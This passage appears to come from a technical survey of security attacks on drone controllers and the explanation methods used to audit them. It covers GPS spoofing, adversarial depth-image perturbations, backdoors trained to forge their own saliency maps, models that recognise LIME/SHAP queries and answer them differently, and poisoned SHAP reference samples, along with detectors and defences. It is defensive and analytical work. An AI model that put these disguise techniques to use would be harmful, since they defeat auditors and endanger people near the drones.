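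An attacker inside the drone's software avoids this problem and may also be able to exceed the limit ε. That limit exists because a person might notice an altered photograph, but nobody inspects the depth images of a drone in flight. If a camera with a range of 20 metres stores distances on a scale of 0 to 255, a perturbation of 8 levels moves a surface by about 0.6 metres. A program that compares successive frames might detect such a change, but if the drone has no such program, the attacker has no reason to keep the perturbation that small.

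Such an attacker still needs to know the controller or have a good substitute for it. In one ARB4WM task, perturbations computed on one agent also harmed the others. Averaged over perturbation sizes, the other agents scored about 24 per cent of the maximum when the perturbations came from the most effective source agent, and about 45 per cent when they came from the standard Dreamer agent. Attacks on behaviour can therefore transfer between related controllers, but these results don't show that disguised explanations can too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested transfer only between explainers for the same classifier.

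The most credible threat from small perturbations therefore comes from an intruder who can already write to the image stream and has a copy of the controller. An attacker with only a radio transmitter would do better to spoof the position signal.

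## False sensor data: a correct explanation of a wrong picture of the world

When counterfeit satellite signals shift a drone's estimated position, the explainer correctly attributes the controller's command to its inputs, but the command suits the wrong place. The amount of harm depends on how the controller receives the position and what other evidence of its location the drone has.

### From satellite signals to a flight command

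A satellite receiver calculates its position from the travel times of radio signals. Civilian signals are unencrypted and carry no proof of origin, so a transmitter on the ground can imitate them. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* that most small drones nevertheless use GPS, the American satellite system, as their only navigation source for tasks such as following a route or returning home. Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, can bridge a loss of signal only briefly, because the software has to add up accelerations twice to get a position and small errors grow quickly.

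Autopilots therefore combine several sensors in a state estimator, usually an extended Kalman filter. In ArduPilot, a common open-source autopilot, the filter also uses a magnetic compass and an air-pressure sensor, according to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025). The filter repeats two steps many times a second. It predicts the drone's position from the last estimate and the measured motion, then corrects the prediction with the satellite reading:

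new estimate = prediction + K · (reading − predicted reading)

The gain K sets the weight given to the reading. If the predicted position is 50 metres north of the take-off point, the receiver reads 51 metres, and K is 0.2, the new estimate is 50.2 metres.

The difference in the bracket, called the residual, also serves as a check. PX4, another widely used autopilot, rejects a reading whose residual is too large and may stop using the receiver if such readings persist. A sudden jump of a hundred metres would fail this check. But receivers make errors even when nobody is sending them false signals, so the filter has to accept readings with small residuals. Every false reading it accepts shifts the estimate, and the next prediction starts from the shifted position.

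The navigation software then compares the estimate with the coordinates of the goal:

distance = ‖goal − position‖

bearing = direction of (goal − position) − heading

A position error is more harmful close to the goal. An error of 10 metres at right angles to the line of sight changes the bearing by about 27 degrees when the goal is 20 metres away, but by only 3 degrees when it is 200 metres away. The depth image doesn't depend on the position estimate, so it still shows obstacles where they really are.

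### Leading a simulated drone into an obstacle

Jung and colleagues tested whether false position data alone could make a drone crash. They trained a controller of the common design in AirSim, a flight simulator with realistic images. The controller issued a command every tenth of a second.

In one experiment, the attacker knew both the network and the current depth image and could feed the controller any position, which are very generous assumptions. The drone reached the goal when it wasn't attacked, but under attack it left its course and hit an obstacle. In a more realistic experiment, the attacker knew only the drone's true position and could shift the estimated position no faster than PX4's checks had allowed in a separate test. The obstacle was 100 metres ahead and the goal 150 metres ahead. The drone again hit the obstacle, both when the goal was directly behind the obstacle and when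 it was 30 metres to one side.

Jung and colleagues blame the design, in which a single network has to both seek the goal and avoid obstacles. The same obstacle can therefore produce different commands depending on where the goal appears to be. The goal information also enters the network late, which gives it a strong influence on the output.

In the toy controller, the effect of a false bearing depends heavily on the balance between goal and obstacle. When an obstacle is close (p = 0.8), the drone turns right at between 2.4 and 45.6 degrees per second, whatever bearing it is given. When the obstacle is further off (p = 0.4), changing the bearing from −20 to −60 degrees replaces a right turn of 4.8 degrees per second with a left turn of 9.6. A trained controller should be harder to lead into an obstacle if it gives obstacles enough priority early enough. Jung and colleagues show example flights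 but give no success rates, so their results don't show how often a trained controller fails in this way.

The experiments also did not connect the autopilot to the controller. PX4 ran in a different simulator, Gazebo, and only the limit on how fast the position could shift carried over to AirSim. In a complete system, the controller's turns would affect the inertial readings and therefore the filter's next estimate, which could help or hinder the attacker.

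*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) cites field demonstrations in which researchers used counterfeit GPS signals to take control of a flying aircraft. But the evidence that false positions can steer a learned controller into an obstacle comes only from simulation.

### What the scores show after spoofing

Jung and colleagues computed no explanations, but the toy controller shows what to expect. Suppose the goal is 20 degrees to the left, an obstacle is close, and spoofing makes the goal appear 60 degrees to the left.

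| | Honest reading | Spoofed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing to the goal (degrees) | −20 | −60 |
| Proximity of the obstacle | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Yaw command (degrees per second) | 21.6 | 16.8 |
| Shapley value of the bearing | −7.2 | −21.6 |
| Shapley value of the obstacle | 28.8 | 38.4 |

The obstacle's score rises by a third although nobody has altered the depth image. The reason becomes clear when the formula is multiplied out:

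yaw = 0.6·b + 30·p − 0.6·b·p

The last term depends on both inputs, and the Shapley value divides it equally between them. The obstacle's share is 30·p, which is 24 in both columns, plus half of the last term. That half grows from 4.8 to 14.4 when the bearing changes.

The camera is working correctly, but an investigator who compared the two explanations might reasonably check it first, because the obstacle's score is by far the largest and has risen sharply. A changed score shows that an input now plays a different part in the command, and the cause may be a false reading from another sensor. The explanation could also reassure an operator at the wrong moment, because the obstacle seems to be pushing the drone away harder than before when the drone is actually swerving less.

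If a radar track gives the investigator the true position, the investigator can use the true reading (−20, 0.8) as the baseline and the spoofed reading (−60, 0.8) as the input. Only the bearing differs, so it receives the whole change in the command, −4.8 degrees per second, and the obstacle receives zero. These scores show how the false reading changed the command, which scores computed from the usual baseline of open air cannot do. The calculation requires the true bearing, so it cannot be used to discover an attack.

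### Why a better explainer cannot detect the attack

Let h(s) be the readings that honest sensors would produce in situation s, and let ỹ be the false readings that reach the controller. Suppose there is some other situation s′ in which honest sensors would produce exactly these readings, so that ỹ = h(s′). Then for any explainer a,

a(ỹ) = a(h(s′))

The two sides are equal because the explainer receives the same input in both cases. If the explainer uses random samples, as LIME does, its results can differ from run to run, but each possible result has the same probability in both cases. The argument applies to every explainer, however faithful, and to any alarm that uses only the current readings and their scores.

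Medici, LaValle and Sakçak (2025), in *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents*, call such a case an illusion: the robot's internal state is plausible, meaning that its own model of the world allows it, but does not correspond to reality. In their example, a robot finds its position from the strength of signals from three towers. Its model gives the signal strength at distance d from a tower of power s as s/(1 + d²). If the power is 101, a strength of 1 means the tower is 10 units away. If somebody lowers the power to 26, the strength is 1 at a distance of 5 units, and the robot, still using 101, calculates twice the true distance.

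Not every false reading creates an illusion. Each distance defines a circle around its tower, and if the three circles do not meet at a point, the readings contradict the robot's model. To stay hidden, an attacker has to keep the three signals consistent.

The common drone controller makes this easier for the attacker because it has no map, so almost any bearing can occur with almost any depth image. A drone with accurate sensors would receive the toy reading (−60, 0.8) beside an obstacle with its goal well to the left, and the scores of −21.6 and 38.4 are the correct explanation for that drone. With a map, the software could detect a mismatch, such as a tree in the camera image where the estimated position implies an open field.

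To detect the attack, the drone needs evidence beyond its current readings. It can use past readings, because a sequence of false positions may conflict with the motion that the inertial sensors measured. But if all the readings since take-off could have come from a flight without an attack, the drone cannot detect the attack from them either. The other option is an independent sensor that the attacker cannot control and whose readings differ between the real situation and the imitated one.

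### A test of the argument on drone swarms

Drones that fly in a group can measure the distances between them by radio and compare these with their satellite positions. If one drone's position is false, the distances no longer agree. Park and Yoo examine an attack that shifts every drone's apparent position by the same amount c. The shift cancels out of every comparison:

(zᵢ + c) − (zⱼ + c) = zᵢ − zⱼ

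A detector that uses only relative positions therefore receives the same input as it would in a flight without false sensor data, so it should do no better than chance.

Park and Yoo checked this in simulation, with 200 runs for each condition. They measured the probability that a detector gives an attacked run a higher score than an unattacked one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Two existing kinds of relative detector scored between 0.48 and 0.56 across three speeds of drift. The 0.56 is presumably statistical noise, since the algebra leaves no signal to detect. A detector with an independent position reference scored 0.73 at the slowest drift and 1.00 at the other two.

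Recorded flight data also helped detect attacks. A slow false drift leaves a faint pattern in the series of residuals from a drone's Kalman filter, and Park and Yoo wrote a monitor that searches the recorded series for this pattern after the flight. At each of four drift speeds, the monitor detected the attack in all 20 runs, although ArduPilot's built-in alarms did not go off. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten unattacked runs. In a further test with even slower drifts, it detected only one attacked run in ten at the two slowest speeds, no better than its false-alarm rate.

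There is a strong reason to record the residuals as well as the final position estimate for accident investigation: they may reveal a false drift even when nobody has a radar track. But they cannot show where the drone was, so the investigator still could not calculate the explanation that correct position data would have produced.

An independent reference makes it possible to recover the drones' true positions. In the swarm experiments, some drones had one, such as a camera that recognises landmarks at known places. The recovery program works out the shape of the formation from the distances between the drones, then places that shape on the map to fit the reference positions. Park and Yoo ran the real ArduPilot software on eight simulated drones, four of them with a reference, while spoofing displaced the whole group by about 10.1 metres. Over 20 runs, the program's median error in locating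 the other four drones was 0.39 metres.

The method needs at least three correct references that do not lie on one line. The error was only 0.31 metres when a quarter of the references were false, but 2.27 metres when half were. The simulated camera was accurate to about 6 centimetres while the landmarks were in view, and quickly became unreliable beyond about 4 metres. A reference can also drift by itself. If its drift begins at the same time as the attack and has the same form, no calculation on these data can separate the two, so the original ambiguity recurs at the reference sensor.

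These results support the argument well, since each kind of detector succeeded or failed as the argument predicts. But they come entirely from simulation, without any radio transmission, and a perfectly equal shift across a large swarm is an idealisation.

### Watching the controller's own expectations

Many controllers are trained with a second network, the critic, which can help detect spoofing. The critic learns to estimate a command's value, meaning the total future reward that will follow from that command in a given state. A finished controller can fly without its critic, but the critic can keep running as a monitor.

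Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, tried this on a simulated drone that flies to a goal past a moving obstacle. In flights without spoofing, the value rose gradually towards zero as the drone completed its mission. Once spoofing made the drone's reported position drift slowly from its true position, the value stayed low and the mission failed.

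Their detector looks for the moment when the pattern in a series of values changes. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible length of time since the last change. Long stretches remain probable while new values fit the established pattern. When the values stop fitting, probability shifts to short stretches, because these contain little past data that could conflict with the new values. The detector raises an alarm when the most probable stretch is shorter than a set limit.

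Panda and Guo compared their detector with a neural network trained on normal flights, a standard statistical test for changes, and a threshold on the satellite signal over 20 test episodes. They describe its accuracy as approaching near-perfect, with fewer missed attacks and false alarms than the alternatives. The test was small and covered only one type of attack, which ended in obvious mission failure.

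The limit argument also applies to this detector. A single value, like an attribution, is a function of the current readings, so it cannot distinguish a spoofed drone from one that is really in the situation that the false readings imitate. The useful evidence is in how the values change over time. In these tests, the readings implied that the drone had stopped making normal progress. If false positions implied steady progress towards the goal, the values could look normal while the drone flew somewhere else. The value may also drop without an attack, for example when a drone meets unexpected traffic. A value monitor is therefore better at detecting that a mission is going badly than at identifying the cause.

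### Acting and explaining under several possible positions

When two position sensors disagree, the drone may be unable to tell which one is false. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that works without identifying the false sensor. It assumes that an attacker may control up to s of the drone's p sensor readings. For every possible group of p − s readings, it checks whether recent measurements in the group are consistent with one another, with the commands already given and with the known limits of sensor noise. Each group that passes yields a plausible position and velocity, with a margin for noise. If the assumption about the attacker holds, the true position and velocity lie within one of these margins.

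The system then chooses the command closest to the controller's own that would be safe in all the plausible states. If no such command exists, the drone stops. Tan and colleagues tested this in simulation and on a real drone that had to stay inside a permitted area, with two copies of each position and velocity reading. Under an attack on its sensors, the real drone behaved safely only with the system. The copies have to be independent, because two GPS receivers that pick up the same counterfeit signal will report the same false position.

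The same idea would suit explanations, although Tan and colleagues did not apply it to them. If one sensor puts the toy controller's goal 20 degrees to the left and another puts it 60 degrees to the left, the explainer can calculate scores for both readings. The obstacle contributes 28.8 in one case and 38.4 in the other, so an operator can be confident that it dominates. The bearing's contribution is uncertain and lies somewhere between −7.2 and −21.6. Two explanations take longer to read, but showing only one would hide the disagreement between the sensors.

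### Measuring the gap between perceived and true clearance

An attribution gives no indication of how wrong the readings behind it are. In a simulator, where the true positions are known, researchers can measure this directly. Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, define the perception-reality divergence of a flight as

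smallest perceived clearance − smallest true clearance

where clearance is the distance to the nearest obstacle. If the drone passes 3 metres from an obstacle while its readings never show less than 8, the divergence is 5 metres.

Their drone has no camera. It gets the positions of other aircraft from their radio broadcasts and subtracts its own estimated position. A false satellite position therefore corrupts the clearance as well as the goal's bearing, and spoofing can make an obstacle appear further away than it is. This makes such a drone more exposed than the design that Jung and colleagues attacked, where the depth camera still measures clearance correctly. The simulation uses a type of broadcast that is unusual for small drones. Sharifi and colleagues note that American rules generally discourage or prohibit small drones from transmitting it.

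Panda and colleagues trained their controller with gradually stronger disturbances to its inputs, then tested it against spoofing it had not encountered in training. Under a constant position error, it reached the goal in 99 to 100 per cent of 100 test episodes, against about 20 to 24 per cent for the best competing controller trained for robustness. An ordinary controller, without robustness training, did better than that competitor but far worse than the new one. An episode counted as a success if the drone reached the goal within 500 steps, even if it had come too close to another aircraft on the way.

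In a separate test, the attacker shifted the drone's apparent position away from nearby obstacles by up to 8 metres. Most controllers still reached the goal, but the new one took a median number of steps up to about 22 per cent lower than the best robust competitor's. It also had the smallest divergence at every traffic density.

Panda and colleagues' set-up suggests that the divergence is small because of the route the drone takes. This is a simpler explanation than their own, which is that the controller has a more accurate internal picture of the danger. The controller does not correct its position estimate, and the attack takes effect only when the drone comes near an obstacle. A controller that keeps further away gives the attacker less opportunity, so its divergence is smaller even if it is deceived just as thoroughly at close range. The smaller divergence is still a real advantage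 in flight.

The divergence would be useful alongside attributions in simulator tests. From a high obstacle score and a divergence of 5 metres, an engineer could tell that the controller had responded to the obstacle but misjudged its distance. During a real flight, nobody can calculate the divergence without an independent measurement of the true clearance, and a drone with such a measurement could use it to avoid the obstacle.

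## Tampering with the model or the explanation software

An attacker who gains access to the system before take-off can alter the controller or the program that explains it. The attacker then does the difficult computing before the flight, instead of having to find a new small perturbation for each frame. Access may come through a contractor that trains the controller, a contributor of training data, a server that distributes updates, or the explainer's code and settings.

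### Backdoors that include the explanation

To plant an ordinary backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small square, to some training images and gives them all the same false label. The network learns to give that label whenever the square appears. Explanations tend to expose the backdoor, because the saliency map highlights the square the network relies on. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) showed that an attacker can also train the network to produce a chosen explanation along with the false label.

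They start from a finished classifier and continue its training on a mixture of clean images and copies with the trigger. For an image x with label y, the training minimises

(1 − λ) · L(F(x), y) + λ · D(a(x), r)

L penalises a label other than y, D measures how far the network's explanation a(x) is from a target explanation r, and λ sets the balance between the two. For a clean image, y is the correct label and r is the original network's explanation, so almost nothing changes without the trigger. For an image with the trigger, the attacker chooses both y and r, and the three goals in the table differ only in this choice.

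The results are for Grad-CAM and ResNet20, a small classifier. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of ten kinds of object. The original network labelled 91.9 per cent of the test images correctly. The trigger was a bordered white square of 4 by 4 pixels.

| Goal | Label with the trigger | Explanation with the trigger | Accuracy on clean images | Result with the trigger |
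|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a chosen explanation | Correct | A square picked by the attacker | 91.5% | 89.3% labelled correctly |
| Draw attention elsewhere ("red herring") | Attacker's | The same square | 91.7% | 100% given the attacker's label |
| Hide the attack ("full disguise") | Attacker's | The original network's | 91.2% | 100% given the attacker's label |

A square in the saliency map is easy to measure but would alert any viewer, so Noppel and colleagues also trained red herrings that show a fixed, random-looking pattern. An analyst might mistake this pattern for a failure of the explainer. A single network could also respond to four triggers, each with its own false explanation.

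The attacks worked on two other explainers, the plain gradient and a method that passes relevance scores backwards through the layers. In the red-herring and full-disguise attacks, the model gave the attacker's label to at least 99.6 per cent of images with the trigger. The plain gradient was the hardest explanation to control. Under full disguise, its average distance from the original explanation was 0.61, compared with 0.12 for Grad-CAM, although the maps still looked similar.

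Full disguise also defeated SentiNet, a detector that uses Grad-CAM to cut out the most influential region of an image, then pastes it into other images to see whether their labels change. A classifier using SentiNet's measurements distinguished triggered from clean images with at least 97 per cent accuracy when the backdoor was ordinary, but at most 66.4 per cent when it was disguised. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

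The method also works on data other than images. Noppel and colleagues attacked a detector of malicious Android apps, using ten rare web addresses as the trigger. Every malicious app containing the addresses passed as harmless, and the ten highest-scoring features were almost exactly the ten harmless ones the attackers selected. However, the backdoor affected the results of ordinary tests. Among apps without the trigger, 57.4 per cent of those the detector flagged were malicious, down from 65.9 per cent before the attack.

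None of these models controls a drone. The training objective would be easy to adapt to a controller by replacing L with a difference in yaw rate. The trigger would be harder to adapt, for the same reasons that perturbations are difficult outdoors. In a depth image, it has to be a shape, perhaps a particular arrangement of poles. An unusual goal distance might work better, since Grad-CAM does not score the numerical readings.

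The attack also requires more access than an ordinary backdoor. An attacker must control the training procedure to add the explanation term, so being able to contribute training examples is not enough. As with small perturbations, a disguise built for one explainer mostly failed on the others. An attacker could include several explainers in the objective, but Noppel and colleagues did not test this.

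### A defence and what it assumes

Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, looked for the place where such backdoors settle. They compared 36 attacked networks with the originals and found part of the attack in the batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel (one feature map) of a convolutional layer:

output = γ · (z − μ)/σ + β

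Here μ and σ are the channel's average and spread, recorded during training, and γ and β are learned numbers. The defence discards all four and normalises each channel with the average and spread of the images being processed. It needs no retraining.

On CIFAR-10 with Grad-CAM, the defence cut the success of the red-herring attack from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, and the network again labelled 84 per cent of the triggered images correctly. The success of the full-disguise attack fell from 100 per cent to zero. The defence worked less well with plain gradient explanations. On a collection of German traffic signs, a backdoor disguised against that method still succeeded 57 per cent of the time.

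The defence requires a network with batch normalisation. Kadir and colleagues found that networks without it were just as easy to attack, so a malicious supplier could deliver one of those. The defence also works best on batches of more than five images. A controller that issues ten commands a second would have to wait half a second to collect five frames, although a single image already gave fairly good results. An investigator with recorded images would not have to wait.

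A more serious problem is that normalising by the current image can erase information a controller needs. Suppose a channel responds to closeness, with the value 0.8 everywhere when a nearby wall fills the view and 0.2 everywhere when the wall is distant. Subtracting the channel's own average gives zero in both cases. A drone has to know how far away the wall is, whereas a classifier can name a traffic sign without knowing its distance. Anyone who wants to use this defence on a controller should first test whether the controller can still fly the drone.

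### Models that detect the explainer's queries

LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP explain a model by querying it with altered inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that these inputs look different from real data, so a model can treat them differently. Their construction combines a model f that the attacker wants to use, a harmless model g, and a detector trained to tell real inputs from altered ones.

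output = f(x) if x looks real, g(x) otherwise

The explainer's queries mostly reach g, so it describes g, while real cases go to f.

The experiments used tabular personal and social data. In each, f used only a sensitive feature, either race (the two crime data sets) or gender (the credit data set). The model g used a feature unrelated to race for the crime data and loan payments relative to income for the credit data. The table shows how often the sensitive feature was no longer ranked as the most important.

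| Data | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Real cases decided as f would, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The last column shows a weakness of the attack. To fool SHAP, the combined model mistook some real cases for queries and handled up to a quarter of them differently from how the attacker intended. The LIME version did not have this problem. LIME was completely fooled once the detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed queries and false alarms, rose above about 0.8, whereas SHAP's explanations degraded gradually from a score of about 0.45.

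Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, tried to exploit this difference by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. On COMPAS, the product identified race in over 80 per cent of cases until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, after which the rate fell gradually. But the attacks were built against LIME or SHAP alone, and Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison needs one built against the product. They also did not test whether the product is a good explanation, and there is reason to doubt that it is. If LIME and SHAP both gave the toy controller's bearing its score of −7.2, the product would be +51.84, and a goal that pulled the drone left would appear to have pushed it right. An attacker could also make the product zero by driving just one of the two scores to zero.

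### Would blanked sensor readings give a drone explainer away?

To compute Shapley values for the toy controller, the explainer needs commands for four pairs of bearing and proximity: the real reading (−20, 0.8), the baseline (0, 0), and the mixtures (−20, 0) and (0, 0.8). A real drone often meets an open view with its goal to the left, so an attacker cannot safely change the command for (−20, 0). But real bearings have many decimal places and are almost never exactly zero, so the attacker can add a rule that makes the drone swerve left at 30·p instead of right when the bearing is exactly zero.

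The rule changes only the command for (0, 0.8), from 24 to −24. If the bearing comes first, it contributes −12 and the obstacle 33.6, as before. If the obstacle comes first, it now contributes −24 and the bearing 45.6. The averages are 16.8 for the bearing and 4.8 for the obstacle; without the rule they were −7.2 and 28.8. They still add up to 21.6, so checking the sum does not reveal the tampering. The drone flies as before, but an auditor concludes that the drone hardly reacts to obstacles.

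The same trick could work on a real controller whose explainer blanks patches of the depth image or inserts one fixed obstacle-free picture, since either leaves a recognisable pattern. Slack and colleagues found that their attack was stronger when SHAP replaced missing values with zeros, which is a form of blanking. Nobody in these studies tried it on a controller, but the calculation doesn't rely on any special property of the toy controller.

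Replacement values from real flights would be harder to recognise. Replacing the whole image or bearing with a recorded one produces a believable input, since almost any bearing can occur with almost any depth image. Replacing only patches within an image leaves visible edges, so the result is not believable.

DeepSHAP and Grad-CAM do not send such a series of queries. They require the model file, and an auditor who has it can also search the code for a separate detector. The auditor would find no such code if the attacker had trained the rule into the controller's own weights.

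### A poisoned or badly chosen reference sample

SHAP software often uses a sample of reference situations as its baseline and averages the Shapley values over them. Editing that sample changes the explanation without changing the controller.

This example reuses the toy reading (−20, 0.8), with ten references that all describe open air, (0, 0). Some of these references are then replaced with (0, 1), which describes a drone touching an obstacle straight ahead. Measured against (0, 1) alone, the obstacle's value is −7.2, because the real obstacle is farther away than the one in the reference. The bearing's value is −1.2.

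| References replaced | Obstacle | Bearing | Average command over the references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 28.8 | −7.2 | 0 |
| 4 of 10 | 14.4 | −4.8 | 12 |
| 8 of 10 | 0 | −2.4 | 24 |

With eight replacements, the obstacle gets no score, even though it is why the drone is swerving. An engineer can accidentally produce a similar result by drawing the sample from a simulator run full of near-collisions.

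An auditor could check that the average reference command, shown in the last column, is close to what the drone does in ordinary flight, but an attacker can choose references that pass this check. At the reference (−50, 0.5), the goal's pull to the left exactly cancels the obstacle's push to the right, so the command is 0, as it is in open air. Against that reference, the obstacle scores 15.3 and the bearing scores +6.3, so the bearing's score has changed sign even though the average command looks normal. An auditor therefore has to examine the reference situations themselves. Signing and version control can then show whether the sample in use is the one the auditor approved.

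The crudest attack on explanation software replaces its output. A certifier who can recompute the scores will catch this, but people who depend on a remote service will find it harder to detect. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) reports experiments in which users needed an impractically large number of queries to detect manipulated explanations.

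### Using explanations to find poisoned drones

Explanation methods can also help defenders detect poisoning attacks on autonomous drones, as Ottun, Akintola and colleagues (2024) demonstrated in *AI Robustness against Attacks in City-Scale Autonomous Drone Deployments*. Their abstract does not mention attackers who anticipate this check.

*Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms* (Asadi, Rădulescu and Nowé, 2025) gives figures for a related task. In the simulation, a random forest (a large set of decision trees) predicts from the drones' positions which of them should team up to observe a point of interest. It does not steer the drones. The attacker adds training examples with false positions and poor teams.

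Asadi and colleagues compared the SHAP values of clean and poisoned models on 100 samples. The values did not differ significantly with 20 per cent of the data poisoned (p = 0.26), but they did at 30 and 40 per cent (p < 0.001). At 40 per cent, however, the model's accuracy had fallen from 91 to 63 per cent, which an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed without any explanations. The comparison also requires a model known to be clean.

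The tests included no attacker who tried to preserve the SHAP values. Such an attacker would probably not poison a third of the data. A backdoor that acts only on a rare trigger leaves the average scores over 100 ordinary samples almost unchanged.

*FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026) uses attributions to help investigators check a crashed drone's network for backdoors. Some drones keep learning during flight, and an enemy can poison that learning by placing triggers in the scenery. If the drone is lost, the altered network is lost with it, because the radio link is too slow to transmit the whole network after every update. Before the flight, FIRA scores groups of neurons by their contribution to the network's outputs, and the drone sends home only the updated weights of the highest-scoring groups. After a crash, investigators insert these weights into their own copy of the network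 and run an existing backdoor detector on it.

In simulations with the PX4 and ArduPilot autopilots, FIRA correctly traced 46 of 48 crashes (95.8 per cent) to the poisoned network. Sending 5 per cent of the neuron groups was enough to detect the poisoning. A backdoored network caused all 48 crashes, so the tests did not measure how often FIRA would wrongly attribute a crash to a clean network.

Huang and colleagues based their attacks on earlier research and did not design them to evade the selection of neuron groups. An attacker who knew which groups the drone transmits could try to confine the poisoning to the groups it does not transmit. That would be difficult to do by manipulating the scenery alone, since the attacker does not control which weights change during learning. The method also assumes that nobody has run malicious code on the drone, so it does not cover an attacker who tampers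 with the explainer or the update.

### What explanations disclose

Even an explanation that nobody has tampered with can help an attacker, because it contains information about the model and its data that the output alone does not. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies in which attackers used explanations to copy a model, to find out whether a given record was in its training data, or to reconstruct private inputs. Detailed explanations can make a model easier to copy. In one of the studies, a copy of a small image classifier reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 queries when each query returned gradients, but needed 1,000 when each returned only a label. The risk depends on the kind of explanation, how the attacker obtains it and what the attacker already knows, and the review found no type of explanation that is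 always unsafe and no defence that always works. Switching off the explanation service may not be enough, since an attacker can sometimes derive explanations from the model's outputs or steal a report made for somebody else.

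## Attack detectors built on explanations

An attack on a controller's camera image has to change the command while barely changing the image. It does this by giving influence to pixels that normally matter little, so the attributions may look odd even when the image looks normal. A defender can therefore train a second network, the detector, to recognise attacks from the attributions. This works if the attributions differ reliably between clean and attacked inputs, even if they are not faithful or readable.

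### SHAP signatures

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, built an early detector of this kind for image classifiers. They applied DeepSHAP to the last layer before the output, whose units respond to high-level features of the image, rather than to the pixels. Their CIFAR-10 classifier has 64 units in that layer and ten possible labels. Each unit gets a score for each label, so every image yields 640 numbers, which they call its signature.

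Images with the same label have similar signatures. When an attack made the classifier label a car as a cat, the signature kept two of the five bands typical of cars and gained part of the pattern typical of cats. Fidel and colleagues suggest that a classifier relies partly on features that are hard to alter, such as wheels, and partly on faint patterns that predict the label well but are easily disrupted. A small perturbation changes only these patterns, so traces of the true label remain.

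Their detector reached an AUC of about 0.97 on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Park and Yoo used the same measure for their swarm detectors, and a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. To check that the detector had not just memorised particular attacks, they left each attack method out of the training data in turn and tested on the missing one, and the AUC hardly changed.

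Saito and Wang (2019), in *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, scored pixels instead and separated clean from attacked ImageNet photographs with over 99.8 per cent accuracy. But they trained and tested their detector on variants of a single attack, which made the task much easier.

### Two detectors for a simulated drone

Hickling and colleagues applied the idea to a drone controller in the AirSim simulator. The drone had to pass obstacles and reach one of two goals about 20 metres ahead. A simulated laser scanner measured distances, which the software converted into depth images. They trained the controller with deep deterministic policy gradient, which also trains a critic to estimate the value of commands and adjusts the controller towards commands with higher estimates.

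The attacker had full access to the network and its depth images, and used the basic iterative method, which alters the pixels in small steps. The attack of Ghorbani and colleagues also works in small steps, but this one aims to change the command instead of the explanation. The detectors were trained on data from attacks of 20 steps, each apparently changing pixels by one brightness level out of 255. The images cover distances up to 100 metres, so one level is about 0.4 metres. The published formula sets no limit on the total change, so 20 steps in the same direction could change a surface's apparent distance by nearly 8 metres.

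About 61 per cent of attacks changed the yaw rate by at least 30 degrees per second. The change was about 53 degrees per second when the obstacle was 2 metres away, and 21 to 26 when it was 3 metres away. At 1 metre, attacks had no effect at any strength. Hickling and colleagues suggest that an obstacle this close fills the image and leaves no edges for the attack to exploit.

The first detector turns the SHAP values into five images, with positive and negative pixel scores in different colours, and passes them to a convolutional network. An attack should lower the usually high scores along the edges of obstacles and raise scores elsewhere.

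The second detector scores numbers computed from the images rather than the pixels themselves. Hickling and colleagues split the controller in two after it has reduced the images to 48 numbers, but before it combines them with the bearing and distance. DeepSHAP scores the 48 numbers as inputs to the second half. A single set of scores carries little information, so the detector passes the sets from ten successive time steps to an LSTM, a type of network with a memory that suits sequences. The LSTM learns to recognise sudden changes in how the controller arrives at its commands.

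| | Image detector | Sequence detector |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | SHAP values of 163,840 pixels | SHAP values of 48 hidden numbers over ten time steps |
| Training data | 4,000 states | 15,000 clean and 15,000 attacked examples |
| Accuracy | 80% | About 91% |
| Time to compute SHAP values | 13.33 seconds | 0.019 seconds |
| Time for the detector's decision | 0.162 seconds | 0.001 seconds |

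Elsewhere, Hickling and colleagues report that computing SHAP values for the image detector takes about 21 seconds. Either figure would allow roughly one check per flight. They also report that the sequence detector was 91 per cent accurate on the data they used to decide how long to train it and 90 per cent accurate in the final test.

A simple network like the one Fidel and colleagues used reached only 56 per cent accuracy on the drone, barely better than guessing. This is plausibly because a classifier has a typical signature for each label, whereas a controller's commands vary continuously and don't fall into such groups.

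The image detector's accuracy of 80 per cent may have a more specific cause. Hickling and colleagues suspect that it misses attacks that hardly change the command, because these may hardly change the SHAP values either. The score is consistent with this. Half the test states were clean and half were attacked, so a detector that caught all the attacks that worked (61 per cent), caught no others and raised no false alarms would score 80.5 per cent. If that is what happened, most of the misses were harmless. The sequence detector must catch more, at least 82 per cent of the attacked examples, to reach its accuracy of 91 per cent.

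Both detectors were tested on the same kind of attack they were trained on. Neither was tested on an unfamiliar attack, the kind of test Fidel and colleagues ran, and nobody attacked the detectors themselves.

### How much the attack reduced course completion

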